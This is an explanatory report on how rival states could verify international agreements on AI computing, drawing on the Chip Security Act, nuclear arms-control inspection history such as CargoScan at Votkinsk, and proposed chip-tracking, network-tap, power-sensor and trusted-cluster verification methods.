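Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on covered chips. Later versions allowed more time and more methods. A July draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted timed replies, a US company's certification that it still controlled its chips, or other methods the department found reliable.

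The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed another version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main terms. Within a year of enactment, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable." The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the customer's approved site. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, so chips might never be required to report their location.

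Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects that "periodic" visits need not be random, and that owners could move incriminating equipment before auditors arrive. The alleged use of dummy servers makes this a serious concern. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that mandatory location features could give attackers a new way into the chips. That risk depends on the method, since a firmware change adds code to the chip and an audit does not. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill does not call for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches.

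In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia had been more positive in private. Foster said the company's representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put it in writing, according to a summary of the interview in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

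The H100 prototype supports Foster's claim that Nvidia could build such a feature. The association has a stronger case in calling it "untested," because published trials have not shown how well the method would resist determined smugglers. In December 2025, Nvidia announced related software, Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. It could indicate which country the chips are in, but Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The software is optional, and a smuggler would have no reason to use it.

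By November 2026, a proposed amendment to the Senate's annual defense authorization bill included requirements for chip security mechanisms (Mollenkamp 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*). On December 3, Scott endorsed a group of chip measures for the defense package (Political Wire 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three chip export bills and that only Scott's approval was still needed. As of December 5, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, and the final text of the package was expected within days. Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a license to operate an advanced GPU, with the license verified before the chip could connect.

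## How did nuclear inspectors handle equipment that neither side trusted?

Export controls serve one government, which can choose its own auditors and landmark servers. Under a treaty, the inspected state also has a say in the equipment, because it may fear that it could be used to spy on it. Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem since the 1980s. They got an X-ray machine working at a Soviet missile factory, but by 2019 no instrument for measuring warheads had satisfied both sides.

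*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes two requirements for an inspection instrument. Authentication gives the inspector confidence that the instrument reports what it really measured. Certification gives the host, the state under inspection, confidence that the instrument leaks no secrets, deliberately or through a malfunction. In a compute agreement, the Verifier would be the inspector and the Prover the host.

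If the inspector brings the instrument, the host will want to take it apart first, because it might contain a hidden memory that records details of the warhead's design. The inspector then has to worry that the host added something, such as a switch that makes the display show a pass on command. If the host supplies the instrument, the inspector has the same worry from the start. The inspector could check for tampering by taking the instrument home afterward, but the host will not let it leave once it has taken secret measurements.

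Testing the instrument on a radioactive source of known strength will reveal a broken detector or clumsy sabotage, but not a hidden switch that stays off during the test. Functional tests of a chip likewise miss a trojan that nobody has triggered.

### X-raying missiles at Votkinsk

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. A factory at Votkinsk, in the Ural Mountains, could still make a larger missile, the SS-25. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at the factory gate to make sure no SS-20s came out. Their main instrument was to be CargoScan, an American X-ray machine big enough for a railcar.

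The United States and Soviet Union's *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed in December 1989, allowed the machine to image only strips along the top and bottom edges of the missile's second stage, at 7.2 millimeters per pixel. The strips were enough to measure the stage without showing its middle. The Soviets could shield the rest of the missile and use their own equipment to check the beam's power and when it was on.

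Small radiation detectors on the railcar recorded where the beam fell. Both sides controlled the container that held them. Before each scan, the two sides picked two detectors at random and exposed them to a known dose to check that they worked. If the scan covered too much of the missile, the Americans had to erase the image in front of the Soviets and start again.

The two sides were slow to agree on all this. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987, and it took effect on June 1, 1988, according to a talk published by the National Academies. A year later, Soviet officials still had to approve the technical documents and Soviet engineers had to finish the buildings, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the complexity of some instruments was causing delays, and that Americans had sometimes been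 guilty of technological "overkill".

In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready, but the Soviets disagreed, citing concerns about the storage of the magnetic tapes, the joint procedures and X-ray safety. Lifflander (2015), who was an inspector at the site, recalls in *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets also worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and which design details the image might reveal.

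On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came out of the factory, and the two sides watched it together for more than a week. The Soviets then opened the missile's canister. The inspectors shone flashlights inside and counted three stages, which pointed to an SS-25, because the SS-20 had two. The railcar left without a scan, and two more followed the same day. The US secretary of state protested, and delegations from both capitals spent five days at Votkinsk working out changes to the procedures. CargoScan was in use by the end of March, according to the Federation of American Scientists history.

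It took 27 months from the signing of the treaty to get one machine, CargoScan, working. Until then, the inspectors relied on tape measures and their own eyes, and the treaty survived. CargoScan's task was also easier than a warhead instrument's would be, since it only had to tell one missile from another.

### An instrument that answers only yes or no

Past treaties between the two countries mostly limited missiles and bombers instead of warheads. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* attributes this partly to how hard it is to verify dismantlement without leaking a warhead's design. The radiation from a warhead is good evidence that the warhead is genuine, but a full measurement would also reveal the amount of nuclear material inside and its arrangement.

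An information barrier is meant to solve this by comparing the detector's data with criteria that both sides have agreed on and showing only a pass or a fail. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) uses the term for the surrounding procedures as well as the technology.

The barrier can check an object for agreed attributes, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or compare it with a template, which is a recording of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector might pick that warhead at random from a deployed missile. Template instruments can be simpler and can finish in minutes instead of hours, but someone has to store the template, which is itself secret.

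The INF memorandum used a kind of template without an information barrier. The Soviets presented nine canisters of each missile type, and the Americans chose two of each for neutron measurements. In later inspections, a canister passed if every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 figure. Both sides kept copies of the results, an arrangement neither would accept for detailed measurements of a warhead.

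Kütt and Glaser list the electronics in the main prototypes:

| Prototype | Approach | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| AMS/IB, built by US researchers for work with Russia | Six attributes | Five computers |
| Its successor, NG-AMS | Attributes | A computer running Windows XP and an 8-bit microcontroller |
| TRIS, from Sandia National Laboratories | Template | Two computers |
| UK-Norway Initiative | Plutonium ratio | A modern 8-bit microcontroller |

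The work with Russia, called the Trilateral Initiative, ran from 1996 to 2002 and also involved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Kütt and Glaser conclude that after 30 years of research, no system had satisfied both the host and the inspector, mainly because neither could trust the electronics.

The UK-Norway Initiative is the best documented attempt by two states to build an instrument together. It began in 2007 and was the first such project to pair a country that has nuclear weapons with one that does not. The partners tested two jointly designed prototypes in a June 2009 exercise, according to the UK government (2010). They used radioactive cobalt-60 in place of the real material to avoid spreading weapons knowledge, according to another UK government document.

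A later version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the team tried it on real plutonium at Dounreay, Scotland, in 2012, changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. It could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The paper gives no error rates and calls the device a research tool that would be hard to use in the field.

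In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians played inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. For security reasons, the hosts would not explain how the warhead container was built or share plans of the building. The inspectors therefore could not judge whether the seals and the detector were vulnerable. They also could not judge whether the hosts could fake the measurement, even if the detector itself worked correctly.

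Britain and the United States have gone further, testing methods together on actual warheads and components. The U.S. Department of Energy (2017) says these tests gave very high confidence about which techniques are viable. But the two countries are close allies, so their tests show more about the physics than about whether rivals would trust the equipment.

### Choosing units at random

Random selection gives an inspector some confidence in equipment that the host has supplied. The host provides several identical units, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes others home to dismantle. The host can allow this because those units have never been near a warhead. If the inspector supplies the equipment, the host can likewise pick units at random to examine.

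Suppose the host supplies ten units, and the inspector takes five to a laboratory and uses one of the rest. If the host has altered one unit, there is a 10% chance that the inspector will use it and a 50% chance that it will go to the laboratory. Altering more units does not help the host. With three altered, there is a 92% chance that at least one will go to the laboratory, and only a 5% chance that the host will cheat without being caught.

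The number taken away matters. If the inspector took only one of the ten, a host that had altered five would get away with it 28% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the inspector will recognize an altered unit, as with opening a sample of chips. That assumption is reasonable for an extra wire or radio, but much less so for a change inside a modern processor. Both sides also have to guard the chosen unit until the measurement, or the host could swap it.

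### Processors from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser tried to build an instrument simple enough to examine. Their prototype, IBX II, runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors.

They argue that such a chip can be trusted because it is so limited that a hidden function would be extremely difficult to fit in. Its makers also would have had no reason to plant a backdoor for warhead inspections, since nobody had yet designed the instrument to defeat. Outsiders also know the 6502 unusually well. One group photographed the chip and worked out its complete circuit, and another used that circuit to build a working replica from separate transistors.

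IBX II uses the template approach. Its detector contains a crystal that responds to gamma rays, and an expansion card converts each signal into a number that represents the ray's energy. The computer records 262,144 rays, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection, and sorts them into 12 energy ranges. It then calculates

χ² = Σ (*M*<sub>*i*</sub> − *T*<sub>*i*</sub>)² / *T*<sub>*i*</sub>,

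where *M*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of rays measured in range *i* and *T*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number in the template. If the template has 10,000 rays in one range and the new measurement has 10,300, that range adds 9 to the total. Chance alone would typically add about 1. The object passes if the total is below an agreed limit.

Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt-60 source and 150 of the same source with a little cesium-137 added. The totals for the two groups were clearly separate. The old computer's energy readings were essentially as good as a modern system's, and its program took up only about 4,000 bytes.

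But these were small laboratory sources, and the two sides would still have to negotiate the limit for real warheads. The age of the hardware is also no reason to trust the expansion cards, which Kütt and Glaser designed themselves. One card contains a ready-made power module, which they say a later version could replace with simple parts.

Someone has to check that the processor is really old, because a company still makes the 6502 and a cheat could put a modern chip in an old package. Kütt and Glaser plan to look into confirming the chips' age or comparing them with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope. This should be feasible, because the 6502's features are about 8 micrometers wide, large enough even for infrared photography. Nvidia's H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as the 6502.

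The old processor is adequate because it only has to handle about 2,000 gamma rays a second. Researchers have also proposed using older chips to monitor AI data centers, where there is far more data.

### How far the comparison holds for AI

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concludes, with qualifications, that this history makes a treaty on large-scale AI training look feasible. With enough preparation, Baker argues, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those states have already managed in nuclear arms control.

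Like nuclear inspectors, AI inspectors would have to cover companies as well as governments, protect secrets, watch for well-resourced cheats, and track items with both civilian and military uses. States have accepted intrusive checks before. Nearly all of them have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting AI data centers would cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections.

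The comparison is weaker in other respects. Uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are relatively rare and give off radiation, while chips number in the millions and give off no such signal. Baker also thought in 2023 that states would accept less expense and intrusion for AI because they considered it less urgent, though this could change.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, but that no comparable method can detect harmful behavior by an AI system in advance. This is a strong objection to a treaty on what AI systems may do, but a weaker one to a treaty that only limits the number of chips.

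Baker's conclusion also depends on first developing secure, affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing its owner's secrets. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem of authentication and certification, and their record on it is mixed. Under START I, a later US-Soviet treaty, the host supplied some of the inspectors' equipment and checked the rest, and the inspectors could test it for sabotage. But most of the work under such treaties involved counting and simple measurements. Inspectors had little success when they needed to use complex electronics near something secret. The precedent is therefore encouraging for counting and sealing chips, but much less so for establishing what is inside them.

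Baker also recommends starting with a limited system and strengthening it later, as nuclear inspectors did. The IAEA at first concentrated on sites that states had declared, and it repeatedly missed secret ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments gave the agency much stronger powers. The strongest systems that followed have had no known major failures.

That improvement took decades. AI inspectors might have much less time, since getting CargoScan working took 27 months, about as long as Nvidia has recently taken to release a new generation of chips.

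## Which parts of a compute agreement would depend on chips being honest?

Much of the work under a compute agreement would be counting, which nuclear inspectors did well. Inspectors could count and track chips even if some contained trojans, as long as each was a genuine chip of a known type. They would need honest chips, meaning chips free of hidden functions, mainly if they relied on the chips' own records of what had run on them. Other methods don't use those records, but most are unfinished.

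### What the Verifier has to establish

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on large-scale AI work, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. An agreement might require safety tests before the wide release of a model, for example, or forbid training above a certain size. The Prover would first declare which chips it had and what it had used them for. The Verifier would then try to confirm four claims:

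1. The declared work took place as described.
2. That work followed the rules.
3. The declared data centers did no other large-scale AI work.
4. The Prover has no hidden data centers, and no large collection of chips scattered over many sites.

A Prover that wants to cheat only has to get past the weakest check. If the Verifier had a 90% chance of noticing a false declaration but a 30% chance of finding a hidden data center, the Prover would hide a data center and face only a 30% chance of being caught.

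The third and fourth claims depend on knowing how many chips exist and where they are. If factories have made a million chips and inspectors can find only 900,000, the other 100,000 could be doing forbidden work. Inspectors could use several methods to count chips and several to locate them, and these methods require different things of the chips.

| Question | Methods that need chips free of hidden functions | Methods that need only genuine, counted chips | Methods that need neither |
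|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips exist? | None | Factory monitoring, a registry | Whistleblowers, intelligence |
| Where are they? | Signed replies to timed challenges | Inspections, cameras | Whistleblowers, intelligence |
| What ran on them? | Records signed by the chip | Power sensors, network monitors | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence |
| Are any hidden? | Chips that stop working without a license | Tracking every chip from the factory | Whistleblowers, intelligence, satellite images |

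Timed replies require only the root of trust to be sound, not the whole chip. A hidden function could undermine a count if it made a chip much faster than its registered model, because inspectors would count the chips correctly but underestimate their computing power.

### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues sort the most promising methods into six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four claims. One layer uses features inside the AI chip. Two use off-chip devices, one to monitor the data passing between chips and the other to measure physical signs such as power draw. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

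The on-chip layer gives the most complete view of what a chip computes. The chip's firmware would sign a certificate for each job, recording the code, data and model involved. Secure boot would ensure that the chip ran only firmware that did this, and the Verifier, rather than the chip's maker, may be able to approve that firmware.

This layer also depends the most on chips being honest. A trojan could leave a job out of the records or sign a false certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest that extensive design disclosures and hardware checks might solve the problem of untrusted suppliers, but researchers would first have to find a way to match a scanned chip to its source code.

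Accidental flaws are also a problem. By Intel's count, 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology came to light in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after production, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price per unit of computing power, replacing the world's stock of AI chips as of May 2026 would cost about $600 billion, though newer chips provide more computing power for the money.

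The off-chip layers don't rely on the AI chip's own records, but a trojan could still interfere with one of their tests. The Verifier might confirm a declared training run by repeating parts of it, most easily on the same kind of chip. If the Prover's industry made that chip, a trojan in it could compromise the test. The Verifier could instead ask the Prover to convert the code for different hardware. It could also simulate the chip, but one expert warned Baker and colleagues that simulating a chip costs about 10,000 times as much as running it.

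The layers that rely on people need no special equipment and could start soonest. Large projects have many potential witnesses: OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for Gemini. But AI is reducing the number of engineers a project needs. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A secret project might therefore involve far fewer people than GPT-4 or Gemini did, though someone would still have to build and maintain the data center.

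Witnesses could also expose a trojan. A person with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many employees would normally learn of a change to a chip's masks, because the company requires several approvals. Dorschel and colleagues assumed that one person with access to the design files could make a change alone. A company's approvals would offer little protection if its own government had ordered the change.

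Several layers help most if they fail for different reasons. If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had an independent 50% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.5<sup>3</sup>, or 87.5%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a state that could stop its staff from contacting whistleblower programs could also prepare them for interviews.

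### Following chips instead of looking for data centers

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumes that the Prover, the party being verified, is a state willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. It recommends tracking chips rather than relying on searches for secret data centers, because these can be hard to recognize and developers may soon be able to spread one training run over many small sites.

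New chips would be easiest to track, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record the chips there and follow them to registered data centers. At each data center, they would check a random sample against the registry, while cameras and guarded exits made it harder to remove chips unnoticed. This is technically possible today, but states would have to let foreign inspectors in. Chips already in use are harder to track because there are millions of them and nobody has kept a central record.

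Inspectors at chip factories might have two jobs. The first is to check how many chips a factory can make and whether any leave unrecorded. A trojan in the chips would not affect this check. The second is to check that the factory builds the agreed security features into each chip, which raises all the difficulties of establishing what is inside it. An agreement that relied only on counting chips could omit the second job.

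The MIRI survey also describes a way to rule out large training runs without seeing anyone's code. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates to its parameters, while chips that answer written questions mostly receive and send text. A data center could therefore divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. Inspectors would examine the network equipment, and cameras would monitor it for changes.

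Suppose each group of chips can send 10 megabytes a second to the outside. An update for a model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, is 800 gigabytes and would take about 22 hours to send. The same connection could carry more than a million words of text a second. The Verifier would not have to trust the chips' reports, but it would have to be sure that the chips had no other way to communicate.

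This method is weaker against smaller models and newer training techniques. Over the same connection, sending an update for a model with 10 billion parameters would take only 33 minutes. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that developers have already trained models of that size across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that one project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. The limits would also hinder permitted uses that move more data, such as generating video.

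### The mechanisms a treaty needs most

Ansari, of the University of Chester, rates 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Six of them form the core of a treaty with many members. The last column below adds whether a trojan in the AI chip could defeat each one.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Could a trojan in the AI chip defeat it? |
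|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | No, if inspectors only count and identify chips |
| Controls on factories and chipmaking machines | Partly deployable now, the rest near-term | No |
| Counters in the chip that record its operations | Requires research | Yes |
| Records that prove how a model was trained | Requires research | Yes, if the chip makes the records |
| Separate processor that monitors the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure | Requires research | Less easily, but the added processor must be sound |
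| Off-switches inside the chip | Requires research | Yes |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature, with inspection as the main exception. The two mechanisms that states could at least begin to use now are also the two that don't require honest chips. The ratings are Ansari's own reading of published work, and no panel of experts reviewed them.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work started at the end of 2026, the chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. States can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. This leverage fades by about 2032 in Ansari's pessimistic scenario and by about 2036 in the optimistic one.

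Ansari argues that the mechanisms don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Even a state could not realistically open and alter thousands of chips one at a time. A backdoor added during design or manufacturing is a more serious danger. It would be in every chip of a production run, and tamper-evident packaging could not reveal it.

Experts disagree on whether hardware mechanisms could ever work between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, published in June 2025, reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". The board also thinks multilateral audits of the hardware and software are needed to build confidence that they contain no backdoors.

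### Which agreements could states verify?

Harack and colleagues rate whole agreements instead of single mechanisms. They deliberately make pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can spread training over many data centers with little loss of efficiency.

| Type of agreement | Example | Verifiable today (2025) | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer knowledge | Sharing what states know about AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
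| Transfer resources | Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources | Working toward a shared international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Prepare for emergencies | Detecting and responding to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data centers | Rules on what their chips compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate weapons | Rules on weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

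"Political limits" means that the state sharing knowledge or chips must be willing to risk misuse. The five years begin when states start working seriously on verification, so the table is not a forecast for 2030.

The row on regulating data centers is the most relevant to a compute agreement, and it has the largest change, from "no" to "yes". Harack and colleagues describe two ways to reach that "yes". One uses the confidential computing features already in some AI chips, so those chips must be sound. The other adds new equipment to the network to make a cryptographic record of all traffic. Both would use a jointly controlled data center to check the records without exposing either side's secrets. Because the second way does not rely on features in the AI chip, the "yes" doesn't depend on solving the problem of verifying a leading-edge chip.

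### Demand for an agreement

No compute agreement is in force. Much of the recent pressure for one has come from inside AI companies. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The number of signatories later reached 1,324, and Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among them.

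In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed US legislation that would let the government block risky training and would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let the industry shape the rules to its own advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already objected to Amodei's first essay, asking whether the industry should police itself.

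The American and Chinese governments have both resisted an AI slowdown. On September 14, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" that would hamper global AI governance (ChinaTechNews, *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026).

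Less than two weeks later, the two countries agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which scheduled the next exchange for November. The dialogue's stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, a much smaller commitment than opening data centers to each other's inspectors.

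## Can rival states check AI computing without trusting the AI chip?

Counting chips does not show what they compute, so if an agreement limits computation, the Verifier needs evidence from data centers full of chips that it did not make and cannot fully inspect. Harack and colleagues argue that advanced chips are very hard to verify unless both sides build them together. No known method can image all the transistors in a finished chip without destroying it, and opening some chips does not show that the others are free of tampering. But joint production could expose the trade secrets that help keep leading foundries and chip designers ahead, and their home governments would see that loss as an economic and even a military risk.

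Opening a random sample of chips helps only if cheating requires altering many of them, and Harack and colleagues warn that one may be enough. A single altered chip in a group of accelerators that share unencrypted data could expose much of the data the group handles.

The published answers either bring both sides into the factory or find something other than the AI chip to trust.

### Watching the factory together

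*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines attacks from design through manufacturing and finds that no single defense gives enough protection. It recommends combining several, with the strictest checks for the chips that would do the most damage if compromised. The Pentagon grades its chips on a similar principle, but it sets the grades alone. Treaty partners would have to agree on the grades, and one side might fear a chip that the other considers routine.

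To deal with secrecy, Ilhan and colleagues suggest neutral verification bodies and ways to share factory data without revealing its confidential parts. They base this on a survey of existing techniques rather than a factory trial. A neutral body would need people who understand leading-edge manufacturing, and many of them work for the few companies it would inspect.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists more limited tasks for factory inspectors, such as confirming that a factory stays under an agreed number of chips or makes only authorized designs. To confirm the design, inspectors would again have to find out what is in the silicon.

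*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a joint review of the design. One side would share its design documents and source code, and experts from both sides would go through each decision in detail. They would investigate any suspicious choice that the designers could not justify, and correct flaws in the next generation. The review might expose an unexplained circuit in the plans, but it would not show that the factory followed them.

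### Matching a chip to its source code

In an appendix on hardware security, Baker and colleagues outline how to secure everything a technical check depends on, from the Verifier's software down to the silicon. At each level, someone has to disclose the design, confirm that the disclosed design is the real one, test it for weaknesses and deal with any that turn up. For chips, inspectors could confirm the design by taking apart a random sample, scanning the layers and checking the recovered circuit against it. They could oversee manufacturing instead, or do both.

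The last part of the scanning check, determining whether a scanned layout matches the code that describes the hardware, is still an open problem. Design software can turn the same code into many different layouts, so an inspector cannot simply generate one and compare it with the scan.

A partial match could also mislead inspectors. A chip might contain a respected open-source root of trust as a decoy, with the real control elsewhere. Firmware is also hard to check, because in secure boot it verifies itself, and malicious firmware could hide its own flaws. Inspectors might therefore have to scan the memory that stores it.

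Baker and colleagues warn that all this may be slow, difficult and expensive. They suggest that disclosing designs may harm companies less than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the design information for leading AI chips. That reason carries little weight for a company whose newest designs are still secret.

The Verifier has simpler options for equipment it owns. It can buy from suppliers it trusts, or run the same computation on devices from different suppliers and compare the results. Several proposals therefore leave the AI chip unverified and put the checks in separate equipment.

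### Putting the checks around the chip

A monitoring device does not need to be as fast as an accelerator, so an older factory could make it using a process both sides can inspect. Nuclear researchers turned to 1970s processors for the same reason. Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install such off-chip devices in as little as several months of focused work, compared with several years for new features inside AI chips. That seems optimistic, given how long it took to get CargoScan working at Votkinsk.

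The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) design puts the AI chip and a separate security processor in one tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor monitors the AI chip and, in some versions, can stop it from doing forbidden work. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device wipes its secrets and can also blow fuses. The AI chip can be as complex as its makers like, because the guarantee depends on the processor and the enclosure.

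Ansari notes that FlexHEG's designers concede that "early versions may need to compromise on security". In smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari adds, protection against side-channel attacks takes up chip area, power and design effort, and the AI proposals have so far left these out. A processor that can stop the AI chip is also an off-switch, and the Prover may fear that its rival will use it. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that risk. More recent FlexHEG work focuses more on monitoring data passed between chips.

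#### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting taps on every data cable between a cluster of AI chips and the outside world. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The tap computes a hash of each block of traffic and sends the Verifier only the hash.
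2. The Prover keeps the traffic, or whatever it needs to recreate it exactly.
3. Later, the Verifier picks some of the hashes and demands the data behind them.
4. The Prover submits that data to a secure checking facility, which computes the hashes again. If the Prover has changed even one bit, they will not match.
5. The facility checks whether the data fits the rules and reports only the result.

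The Verifier would receive very little data. A 400-gigabit link at full capacity carries about 4.3 petabytes a day. If the tap made a 32-byte hash of each gigabyte, the Verifier would get about 140 megabytes a day. The Prover would have the harder job of storing or reproducing the 4.3 petabytes.

Taps capture only data that passes through the cables, so inspectors also have to rule out every other route for data, such as a small radio transmitter. Harack and colleagues warn that this gets harder as electronics shrink. A Prover could also hide information in permitted traffic, for example in the last digits of numbers, where it would look like noise.

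Tapping every connection inside a data center is also impractical, because closely linked AI chips exchange too much data. Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring the traffic in and out of "pods", groups of dozens to hundreds of chips. The Verifier would then have to infer from that traffic what each pod had been doing. Baker and colleagues consider this kind of inference an open problem even with access to the traffic between individual chips.

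The taps could be spying devices. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, open design. The Prover could scan the devices, limit what they transmit and take apart a random sample. The Verifier could use suppliers it trusts and seal the devices in tamper-evident cases. Harack and colleagues suggest that the Prover, the Verifier and a third party could each supply a device for the same cable, with an alarm that goes off if the hashes differ.

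#### Power sensors and sealed enclosures

Sensors that measure power draw provide a rougher check. A data center that does hidden work alongside its declared work will use more power than it should or finish the declared work late. Baker and colleagues propose comparing power readings with what the declared work should require. But the Verifier first has to predict how efficiently the work should run, which researchers cannot yet do reliably enough. If its prediction for a data center of 10,000 chips could be off by 10%, the Prover could use the equivalent of 1,000 chips for undeclared work without being detected this way.

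More detailed readings would help the Verifier but worry the Prover. According to Harack and colleagues, power measurements taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a running model, even with confidential computing switched on. Totals over longer periods don't carry the same risk but reveal less about the work.

Taps and sensors are useful only if nobody can rewire the equipment behind them, so inspectors would check the hardware and then seal it or monitor it. They might also have to be present when technicians replace a failed chip. In a data center with 100,000 chips, that could mean more than one visit a day.

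Military sites are harder to verify because a state may want to hide where its computers are. Harack and colleagues suggest building small data centers in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect and seal a container, and the Prover would then move it to a secret place while its sensors kept reporting. They warn that the Verifier could set off a strong electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and work out the container's position from when the sensors registered it. Shielding and less precise sensors would make that harder.

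### Re-running the work in a shared data center

Baker and colleagues would use "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides help to secure, to compare the records from taps and sensors with what the Prover declared. The Verifier supplies and operates the computers, so it can rely on their results. The Prover controls the room they are in, so it can block radio signals, check people as they leave and limit how much data goes out.

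The cluster would re-run random segments of the declared work to check whether the results were approximately the same. The odds are the same as for opening a random sample of chips, so if 1% of the segments were false, re-running 299 would usually be enough to find a false one. For a training run divided into 100,000 equal segments, that would take about 0.3% of the original computing.

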